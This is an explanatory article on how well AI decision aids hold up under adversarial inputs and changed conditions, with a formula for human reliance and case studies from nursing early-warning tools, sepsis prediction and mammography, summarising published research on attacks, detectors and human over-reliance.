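# Robustness of AI systems that work alongside people: adversarial inputs, changed conditions and the gap between benchmarks and use

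## What robustness means when a person acts on an AI's output

Robustness, in artificial intelligence, is how well a system's performance holds up when someone tampers with its inputs or when the conditions of use differ from those its developers expected. Most research on it concerns software that works alone, such as a program that labels photographs, but with much of the AI in daily use, a person decides, or could decide, what to do with the output. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a detection program has marked a suspicious spot, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or an office worker acts on an assistant's summary of the morning's email. An output can help or do harm only if that person acts on it or lets it stand. How well such a system holds up therefore depends partly on how people behave when the software gets worse.

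### Adversarial inputs and distribution shift

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately made or altered to make an AI system err. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers trained or tested a system on and the data it receives in use, and it can occur without an attacker. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2024), a survey of around 370 papers, gives an example of each from Tesla's cars. Stickers that security researchers placed on the ground fooled Autopilot, and the company's Full Self-Driving software identified the moon as a yellow traffic light.

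Shift comes in several forms. Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when an app for identifying garden plants is built on summer photographs and then used on the same plants under snow. Training the app on winter photographs would fix this. Sometimes the class frequencies change. A symptom checker tuned in January, when most feverish callers have flu, will keep suggesting flu in July, when few have it. The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input now has a different right answer. A bank's credit model may link a certain income and debt with repayment, but in a recession applicants with the same figures default. Collecting more data from before the recession would not fix the model, because the relation it needs to learn is not in that data.

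Most published scores are estimates of expected error. Let D be the distribution that the test cases come from, x an input, y its correct label and f(x) the model's answer. Then:

expected error = the average, over cases (x, y) from D, of 1 if f(x) ≠ y and 0 otherwise

Work on adversarial inputs concerns another quantity. Let S(x) be the set of all versions of x that an attacker may produce under some stated limit. Then:

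worst-case error = the average, over cases (x, y) from D, of 1 if f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in S(x), and 0 otherwise

The words "at least one" matter because S(x) is so large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each number by a single step, or leave it unchanged, S(x) contains about 3 to the power of 150,000 images, almost none of which a camera will ever record. A model can be wrong on a great many of these without any effect on its test score, because the test never samples them, but an attacker can search for them. If the expected error is 1%, the worst-case error is at least 1%, since the unaltered photograph also belongs to S(x), but it could be as high as 100%.

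The limit on S(x) also matters. Researchers commonly set it by distance, and Tocchetti and colleagues list the usual measures: the number of pixels that differ, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel. A sticker on the road changes a few pixels a great deal, so a guarantee against tiny changes to every pixel does not cover it. Adversarial training, the standard way of lowering worst-case error, depends on a similar choice, because developers train a model on attacks generated against it and must first decide which attacks to use.

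Under distribution shift, the relevant measure is still expected error, but taken over the new distribution instead of D. A test set from D does not measure this. The usual way to estimate it is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a site or period not used to build it.

### Adding the person

Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of the person working without it. Let r1 be the chance that the person follows the AI when it is right, and r0 the chance that the person follows it when it is wrong. Suppose, to keep things simple, that h is the same on every case. Joint accuracy, the share of cases that the person and the AI get right together, is then:

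joint accuracy = a(r1 + (1 − r1)h) + (1 − a)(1 − r0)h

When the AI is right, the person either follows it and is right, or decides alone and is right with probability h. When the AI is wrong, the only route to a correct answer is for the person to decide alone and get it right. Subtracting h shows what the AI adds to, or takes from, the person's own performance:

joint accuracy − h = a · r1 · (1 − h) − (1 − a) · r0 · h

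Following an AI's output helps a person when the AI is right and they would otherwise have been wrong, and harms them when the AI is wrong and they would otherwise have been right. Skilled people are more often right on their own, so they have less to gain from such a tool than beginners and more to lose.

In an invented example, a person is right 80% of the time without AI (h = 0.8), follows correct AI outputs 90% of the time (r1 = 0.9) and follows incorrect ones 70% of the time (r0 = 0.7). If the AI is right on 90% of cases, the pair is right on about 91%, better than either alone. If an attack or a change of hospital lowers the AI's accuracy to 60% and the person's habits don't change, the pair is right on about 68%, compared with 80% for the person alone. With these habits, the tool does net harm whenever its accuracy is below about 76%.

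| AI accuracy (a) | Pair, r0 = 0.7 | Pair, r0 = 0.3 | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The AI is identical in the two middle columns. At an AI accuracy of 0.6, a person who follows only 30% of its wrong outputs still comes out slightly ahead. The more credulous person would need an AI with an accuracy of about 0.77 to do as well. The bottom row can also mislead evaluators. The pair's accuracy of 0.68 is higher than the AI's 0.6, so anyone who compares the pair only with the AI will conclude that human oversight is working.

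The overall rate at which people follow the AI cannot replace r1 and r0, because the same rate can produce very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right on two cases in three and people follow it on two cases in three. They score 100% if they follow both right outputs and correct the wrong one, but 33.3% if they follow the wrong output and override one of the right ones. Researchers therefore distinguish over-reliance, when users accept incorrect advice, from under-reliance, when they reject correct advice (definitions used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). In many experiments, participants answer first, then see the AI's answer and may revise their own. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance in such experiments as the share of cases in which the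 user switches to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the AI was wrong and the user had first disagreed with it. For yes-or-no questions, switching rates like this can be used directly as r1 and r0 in the formula.

An r0 of 0.7 is probably not far-fetched. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model got wrong. When participants saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its incorrect answers more than half the time, so r0 was above 0.5 on the questions where the researchers most needed human judgement.

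The formula also gives the person's contribution relative to the AI working alone. A person improves the result by correctly overriding the AI when it is wrong, and worsens it by overriding the AI when it is right. As the AI gets worse, the person has more errors to correct. This fits an older result. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that teams did worse than the AI alone on cases that resembled its training data, and that the gap was smaller on cases that did not. Results on the unfamiliar cases were mixed, and the teams did not reliably outperform the AI even though it did worse on those cases.

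Two of the simplifications are doubtful. The first is that h is constant. If the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases, such as blurred scans, both the gain and the loss shrink, because the person would have been right anyway where the AI is right and wrong where it is wrong.

The other, more serious assumption is that reliance is fixed. In reality r1 and r0 change, and the evidence is mixed on the direction. In *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) conclude from earlier studies that people trust an AI more as it becomes more accurate and that a few conspicuous errors make them hesitate to use it. If so, an attack would limit its own effect, because the model can no longer mislead people once they stop relying on it (r1 and r0 fall towards zero, and joint accuracy returns to h). The same review finds that people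 under tight deadlines tend to follow the AI, while people confident in their own judgement defer to it less. However, an experiment by Chiang and Yin found that people relied on the model more on cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes this result as surprising. A possible reason is that unfamiliar cases also reduce people's confidence in themselves.

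*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five public studies with a total of 1,074 participants. In the chess study, the experimenters lowered the quality of the AI's advice partway through. Players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, though the observation period was only ten trials. Calculations that assume fixed reliance on the AI are therefore best read as describing the period just after a change, before people have adjusted. The length of that period will depend on how soon people discover the errors. A chess player finds out within a few moves, but a clinician may not find out for months, if ever. An attacker could exploit this delay by timing the attack, a possibility that Fan and colleagues explored in simulation.

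### Why benchmarks miss this

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with known answers that researchers use to score a system. The usual design hides the problems above in several ways. One is that developers tend to take the test data from the same source as the training data, so the score estimates only the expected error on D.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration of how narrow such an estimate can be. The researchers built a second test set of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which computer-vision researchers had by then competed for most of a decade. They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-hosting site, a similar range of upload dates, the same labelling instructions and the same crowdsourcing marketplace. Accuracy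 dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tested, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Sampling error could not explain the 11-point drop, since it amounts to only about one point either way on a test of that size. The models also did not seem to have adapted too closely to the old test, because later models, after years of tuning against it, lost slightly less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their old level. The size of the drop depended on how people selected the images, so the 11 points should not be read as a fixed penalty for new data.

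Average accuracy can also hide a serious attack. Suppose an attacker reaches one case in a hundred and makes the AI fail on it every time. In the illustration above, joint accuracy on those cases is (1 − r0)h, or 0.24, for a person who would have scored 0.8 unaided. Overall joint accuracy falls from 0.906 to 0.899, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in most evaluations. The average is the wrong measure if the one case in a hundred is a payment to a fraudster or a missed tumour.

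Standard benchmarks test models without a human user. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much this matters in *ChatBench*. They kept the test questions and changed how the system was used, which makes their study a sort of counterpart to the ImageNet re-test. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers routinely cite for language models. They gave these to two models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, to people working alone, and to people who could chat with one of the models. The main study had 650 paid participants, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

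When the models had to reply with a single letter, the common benchmark format, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer in free text, the average difference fell to 10 points. The gap between the models was 25 points when they worked alone. The gap in accuracy between people using one model and people using another was 9 points, or 5 if they had tried the question first. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

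Part of that shortfall arises before users decide whether to follow the model's advice. The benchmark gave the model the full question and all the answer options, whereas users typed their own, more ambiguous versions. The a in the formula therefore also depends on who is asking. Both models date from 2024, and the gaps may well differ in size for current ones. The more durable finding is that a model's accuracy alone was a weak predictor of its accuracy with a user. Question by question, the correlation between the two was only about 0.45, where 0.88 or more would have been likely if they measured the same thing.

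Research on attacks also largely neglects human factors, judging by a count by Fan and colleagues. They started from security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples, which had 9,275 entries from 2021 to 2025 (including 646 from 2025, which was only partly covered). Filtering for words such as "trust", "perception" and "decision-making" left 5,719 papers. They then used software to compare each abstract with written descriptions of six human-related topics, set a similarity threshold, and checked the results by hand. Nine papers dealt meaningfully with human factors, about one in a thousand of the full list. Four were about trust in AI, three about ethical and social implications, and two about how people perceive altered inputs. None were classified under effects on decision-making, usability or humans in the loop.

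The true number must be higher. The list covers only one preprint server, the method depends on what abstracts mention, and the table has no entry for 2021, although Fan and colleagues cite a study from that year that showed adversarial medical images to human readers. Even ten times as many papers would be less than 1% of the list.

### The argument for testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a task as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Developers build towards what benchmarks reward, so they build substitutes for people. Those benchmarks mostly don't reward qualities that a partner needs, such as asking a clarifying question or admitting uncertainty. The paper proposes measuring how much more effectively a person can reach a goal with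 the AI than without it.

For robustness, their most useful evidence is a 2021 result by Bansal and colleagues, that making a model as accurate as possible can lower the usefulness of the team, because people struggle to predict a highly complex model. In the terms used above, an update can raise a and at the same time raise r0, by moving the errors to places where users do not expect them. No test of the model alone would reveal it. (Kulveit and colleagues do not propose to abandon such tests. A self-driving car plainly needs them, they write, though its deployment also involves drivers who have to take over when it reaches its limits.)

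Studies with people take more time and money than running a model on a stored set of questions, because they require ethics approval, recruitment and payment. Requiring one for every version of a model would greatly slow development. Measuring robustness takes even more cases, because r0 can only be estimated from those where the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who works through 40 cases will see about two errors. Researchers can plant misleading outputs, as one experiment with nurses and an early-warning tool did, but they then have to argue that the planted errors resemble real ones.

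Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing: tests of the AI alone for basic screening, simulated users for rapid iteration on the design, and studies with real participants for systems close to deployment. Shared platforms would spread the expense. The middle tier has some support, since Chang and colleagues found that training a simulated user on part of their data raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points. But Kulveit and colleagues concede that today's simulated users probably underrepresent cognitive biases and fatigue. Both are likely to raise r0, so the simulated tier looks like the weakest of the three for testing robustness, and tools that people will use in a hospital or a car seem to need studies with real participants despite the expense.

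Research on human subjects has long had methods for handling differences in skill and motivation, such as testing each participant under several conditions. These methods are the reply to another complaint, that people vary too much for results to be reproducible. As a first benchmark, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real software bugs from public code repositories and testing four arrangements: a developer alone, an AI alone, and two ways of working together. Researchers would measure r1 and r0 by logging how often developers accept or override the AI and whether they were right to.

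That design would still show only how a pair performs while the AI is working normally. Liu proposes adding a stress test, in which researchers measure people's performance, lower the quality of the AI's advice by a known amount, and measure performance again. The results also have to include performance with good advice, because a person who refuses all help will look perfectly robust. In one of the studies Liu reanalysed, on judgements about art, the participants who held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

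## Nurses using an AI early-warning tool

An early-warning tool estimates from a hospital patient's records how likely the patient is to deteriorate soon, so that staff can act before an emergency. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) measured how such a tool affects nurses' judgement when it is right and when it is badly wrong. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Their laboratory's earlier studies mostly had 20 to 30 participants, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

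### The experiment

Each participant played a nurse monitoring patients remotely and assessed 10 historical intensive care cases. The screen always showed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. In one of the four conditions, participants saw only this information. In another, they also saw the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. In the third, the tool instead annotated the vital signs to mark data relevant to the patient's condition, and in the fourth it gave both the percentage and the annotations.

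For each case, participants rated their concern about the patient on a scale that went up to 10. Good judgement meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others, so a participant who gave everyone an 8 would earn no credit.

The three researchers' commentary, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports the results as changes from unaided performance. Participants' judgement was 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

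Performance can fall by more than 100% if it is measured as a difference between ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and non-emergencies a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, so participants can no longer tell the groups apart. A 120% decline reverses it, so they rate stable patients as slightly more concerning than those about to collapse. The worst predictions therefore removed roughly all of the participants' ability to tell the groups apart, and sometimes slightly reversed their ratings.

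### Why the nurses' own skill did not protect them

The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants without AI found easy, and neither was consistently better. In principle, the two should do well together because each can correct the other's mistakes, but only if the person knows when to disregard the algorithm. Follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. With the algorithm, they rated emergencies as non-emergencies, and non-emergencies as emergencies, in cases they would have judged correctly alone.

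The participants and the algorithm had different strengths, which made the harm worse. The participants were at their best on some of the cases where the algorithm failed, so a joint-accuracy calculation that assumes a person is equally skilled on every case would understate the harm.

AI Frontiers attributes the result to a change in how nurses think when they assess a patient, and rejects the explanations that they made less effort or knowingly left the decision to the AI. Concern ratings are only indirect evidence of how nurses think, but if the prediction influences their assessment, some common advice looks weak. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a bedside guide based on a review of 14 studies, has nurses ask whether an AI alert agrees with their own clinical assessment. That check works best if the nurse has made the assessment before seeing the alert.

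Annotations could in theory have helped because they directed attention to the patient's data, which in some cases did not support the prediction. Adding them to the percentage made no significant difference. On their own, they helped and hurt in the same ways as the predictions, but less. Rayo's explanation, as reported by Ohio State University, is that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

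The response scale may have contributed to the red bar's influence. A predicted risk of 80% converts directly into a concern of 8 out of 10, while an annotation about a rising heart rate still needs interpretation. On a ward, nurses decide whether to go to the bedside or call a doctor, and a percentage may not translate as easily into those decisions. Part of that influence could therefore be specific to this experiment. Showing the AI's reasons next to its verdict did not work as a remedy for over-reliance here, and tests of other interface remedies have had mixed results.

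### What an average would have hidden

Suppose a tool gives its best predictions for 90% of patients and its most misleading ones for the other 10%. If the best predictions improve nurses' judgement by 60% and the most misleading ones worsen it by 110%, judgement improves by 43% on average (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110). A hospital that saw only this average would probably buy the tool, unaware that its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in one patient out of ten. The average stays positive until misleading predictions make up about 35% of the total. This calculation is only an illustration, because most real predictions fall between the two extremes.

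The average also depends on which cases the testers choose, since the same nurses with the same tool would do better on an easier set. Morey and colleagues therefore propose that evaluations of AI in safety-critical work should, at minimum, measure people and AI together and use a range of challenging cases on which the AI's performance is strong, mediocre and poor.

### Joint Activity Testing

Both requirements come from Joint Activity Testing, a method that the laboratory has been developing since 2020. Testers first collect cases of increasing difficulty from the field where the tool will be used, and check that the AI does well on some and badly on others. People who resemble the intended users then work through the cases with and without the tool. Testers score the joint performance on each case and plot it against a measure of how challenging the case was. Ohio State University's *Joint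 Activity Testing (JAT)* calls this chart a joint performance graph. A gentle slope means that people are coping as the cases get harder. Testers look for a sudden drop, which marks the point where the person and machine together break down. The organisation can then accept the tool, reject it or pay for a redesign aimed at that weak point.

Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to let testers extrapolate to scenarios outside the test set. This seems reasonable for harder versions of a problem already in the set, but it is much less convincing for a new kind of failure, such as a disconnected sensor, that no case in the set resembles. AI Frontiers warns that every test will miss some vulnerabilities and that patching the ones it finds can introduce new ones. The researchers would rather evaluations focus on whether professionals can notice an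 AI failure and recover from it.

They also acknowledge that the method takes careful planning and expertise, on top of the usual time and expense of studies with people. To make it easier to use, they are writing software for building test cases and a guide to simplified analysis. Their strongest claim, that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict real-world effects, goes beyond this experiment, which did not study any tool in use on a ward. The narrower claim, that testing the algorithm alone misses a serious hazard, has good support.

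The experiment also differed from hospital work. Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether long practice protects against a wrong prediction. It may not protect much, since wrong AI suggestions have also misled radiologists reading mammograms. Participants judged historical cases on a screen, so they could not see the patient or ask a colleague, whereas a ward nurse can do both and can correct a misjudgment an hour later. On the other hand, participants did not have many other alarms competing for their attention. Ten cases are also too few to show how people's reliance changes over months of false alarms.

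### Misleading predictions without an attacker

An early-warning tool can mislead nurses even when no one has tampered with it. The best-documented example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

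*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The records ran from December 2018 to October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported much better performance. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

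Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model can thus score well under the developer's definition and poorly under the one that matters to a doctor, even with the same patients. Performance also depended on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several external validations.

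The first version also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises after the order looks accurate in validation but adds nothing to what the doctor already knows.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, and Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of organ failure with evidence that doctors suspected an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems immediately after each had switched it on. The older version ran silently for comparison. The new one did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Its AUC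 was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

Performance still varied a good deal between sites:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
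| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The model did better where more of the sepsis began before or soon after arrival. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, and specialist centres such as those in Michigan and Oregon see more of it, in sicker patients. Local routines also mattered, since hospitals differ in how quickly they run a blood count and Epic advises against using scores from the first hour without one. Alert thresholds do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had set its own tuned copy to Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of these cases, and perhaps far fewer.

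Of every 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 59 involved sepsis. About 18 of those patients met the criteria before the model had a usable score, and another 16 never reached the alert threshold. The model flagged the remaining 25, along with about 160 patients who did not have sepsis. Nurses there would therefore see far more false alarms than missed cases, and might come to discount the alerts. A low score could also falsely reassure them, which is closer to what happened in the Ohio experiment, where misleading predictions led participants to rate emergencies as non-emergencies.

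Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. Under the Sepsis-3 criteria, a case counts only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt them to do both, which makes the patient more likely to be counted as a case and the prediction as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2026 study but found that sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the switch. They did not design the study to show whether the model reduced deaths, and they did not measure how staff responded to individual predictions. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

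### CONCERN, a tool that helped on real wards

The trial of the CONCERN early-warning tool provides the best evidence on the other side. *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025, but the details here come from an earlier preprint, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned half of 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States to use the tool, while the other half continued as usual. Each health system took part for a year, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital encounters.

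At any given time in their stay, patients on units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of dying (95% confidence interval about 22 to 47%). In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on those units and 0.95% on units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, as NEJM Journal Watch calculated. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower and stays were shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common, which probably helps to explain the lower mortality, since staff who recognise deterioration earlier will transfer more patients.

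CONCERN uses a different kind of data, namely how often nurses check a patient and how much they write in the record. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient do more of both, sometimes before the vital signs change. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, which it updates every hour and shows to every nurse and prescriber on the patient's team. Nurses' comments in the record otherwise get little attention, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. Unlike the Ohio tool, which gave the nurse a second opinion, CONCERN lets people who can order treatment see that a nurse is worried.

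This probably reduces the harm from wrong predictions. When CONCERN misses a deteriorating patient, it may often be because the nurses have not noticed anything either, so a green icon would not override a correct judgement. In the Ohio experiment, by contrast, the algorithm failed on cases that the nurses found easy. The drawback is that CONCERN can add little when no one at the bedside is worried. It could also amplify a mistaken worry if a yellow icon leads nurses to check more often and the extra checks raise the score.

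Who gets the warning may matter as much as where it comes from. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) tested an older system whose alerts identified high-risk patients well: 10.4% of patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of those without. Yet sending the alerts only to a nurse changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care, perhaps because the nurse was already worried or lacked the authority to act. CONCERN's icon reached doctors too. But the two trials differ in many other ways, so the comparison can only suggest that this explains their different results.

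The CONCERN trial and the Ohio experiment measured different things, so their results are compatible. The trial compared outcomes across all the patients on a unit, and a death after a wrongly green icon counted the same as any other death. It could therefore find a large net benefit even if the tool sometimes misled staff. For a hospital deciding whether to install an early-warning system, net mortality on working wards is surely better evidence than concern ratings from students. The Ohio design is more useful to the system's developers, because it shows which errors staff fail to catch.

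CONCERN's benefit in other hospitals is uncertain. Its developers ran the trial in the same two health systems where they had built the model, training it at one and validating it at the other. The development data came from 2015 to 2019 and the trial ran from October 2020 to October 2022, so the tool kept working despite the changes that the pandemic brought. But it has not been tested with nurses who have different record-keeping habits, and it uses those habits as its input. If a hospital requires checks at fixed intervals, for example, its records might give the model much less information.

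## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, radiologists look for early cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays) and recall women with suspicious findings for further tests. Researchers have tested AI on this task with forged images, deliberately wrong advice and changed equipment, and in a large randomised trial. They used different AI systems in each case, so the results cannot simply be combined.

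### Forged mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, built a cancer-detection model from the mammograms of 1,284 women in Pittsburgh and then attacked it. They trained two image generators, one to add signs of cancer to mammograms of healthy breasts and one to remove them from those of cancerous ones. Both were generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, so the first learns to make them more realistic.

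On 438 unaltered test images, the model had an AUC of 0.82 and correctly classified 44 of the 74 cancers and 319 of the 364 negatives. It then misclassified 69.1% of the altered versions of the 363 images it had classified correctly. Removing signs of cancer caused errors on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), while inserting them caused errors on 209 of 319 (65.5%).

This attack changes what the picture shows. When an attack instead makes tiny changes to every pixel, the tumour is still visible, and Zhou and colleagues expect a radiologist to notice that the AI's verdict doesn't match the picture. But if someone has erased the cancer from an image, a model that finds none has, in a sense, read the image correctly. A radiologist who saw only that image might well miss the cancer too, so the radiologist's unaided accuracy (h in the earlier formula) could fall along with the AI's.

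A radiologist can still protect the patient by recognising the forgery. To test whether radiologists can do so, Zhou and colleagues asked five breast radiologists to label each image as real, not real or unsure, over five sessions. In the first, the readers looked at 100 images they knew to be real, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second, they saw another 100 real images without being told they were real. The third mixed 215 real images with 221 forgeries. In the fourth, for training, they studied 100 real images, each next to its forged version and a picture of the difference between the two, with no further explanation. The fifth repeated the third with 440 new images.

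| Reader (years of experience) | Forgeries spotted, before training | Forgeries spotted, after | Real images recognised, before training | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

After training, two readers spotted more forgeries and the least experienced one spotted fewer. Reader 2 was one of the two who spotted more, but failed to recognise half of the real images. Only Reader 3 became more accurate overall, and the average accuracy of the five was 64% both before and after. Zhou and colleagues say the training showed promise, but judging by these figures, it mostly changed how readily the readers suspected a forgery.

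They also suggest that false alarms on real images may do acceptably little harm, but that seems doubtful in screening, where forgeries would presumably be very rare. Before training, the readers on average spotted 46% of the forgeries and failed to recognise 17% of the real images as real. If one image in 10,000 were forged, readers with those error rates would have about an even chance of catching it and would question some 1,700 real ones. In practice they would surely be less suspicious than in a session where about half the images were fake, but then they would also catch fewer forgeries.

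The readers judged only whether images were authentic. They made no diagnoses and saw no AI advice, so the study cannot show how well radiologists and AI perform together or how many patients would have received a wrong result. A radiologist at work usually has several views of each breast and often earlier mammograms, which might expose a forgery. An attacker would also need access to the hospital's image files, for instance through malware. But image generators have improved a lot since 2021.

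### Software that detects altered images

Software can do much better than these readers, at least against the attacks it has learned to recognise. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on chest CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. Their attacks made tiny changes to the images. One attack cut the accuracy of their mammogram model from 76% to 24% with a limit of 0.004 per pixel, about one grey level in 256 on the usual scale.

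The researchers trained each detector on a mixture of normal and altered images. On mammograms, the best detector separated the two with 100% accuracy at that limit, and the weakest with 67%. The best detector's accuracy was lower on brain scans, at 90%. All the detectors did worse against even smaller changes, though those changes also affected the model's diagnoses less.

Joel and colleagues then compared two defences, a detector and adversarial training, on a set of mammograms, half of which had been attacked. Without any defence, the model was right on 50%. Accuracy rose to 76%, roughly the model's normal level, when they removed the images the detector flagged, and to 67% with adversarial training. Using both gave 70%, less than the detector alone, probably because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on normal images.

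The 100% came from tests on a third of a collection of 1,696 breast lesions, and a perfect score on a set of that size is still compatible with a false alarm on about one genuine image in 200. More importantly, the attackers knew the diagnostic model but did not try to get past the detector. Joel and colleagues themselves describe an arms race between defences and ways to get around them. They also did not test the detectors on forgeries like those from Pittsburgh, which change the anatomy in the picture, so a hospital could not assume that the same software would detect those forgeries.

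### Readers who follow wrong advice

A wrong suggestion can mislead a radiologist even when the image is genuine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a suggested category, which the readers believed was the output of a new AI product. In fact the experimenters had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make it credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to a 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*

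When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right on 19.8% of mammograms, moderately experienced readers on 24.8% and very experienced readers on 45.5%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of r0, the chance that a person follows the AI when it is wrong. Joint accuracy on wrong outputs is (1 − r0)h, where h is the readers' accuracy without advice. If h was 80%, r0 was about 0.75 for the inexperienced readers, 0.69 for the moderately experienced and 0.43 for the very experienced. The 80% is an assumption and probably too high, since it comes from mammograms with a correct suggestion. A lower value would reduce all three estimates.

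Long experience, which the nurse experiment could not test, only partly protected these readers. Five radiology societies cite the result in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* and caution against assuming that a reader and an AI will catch each other's errors.

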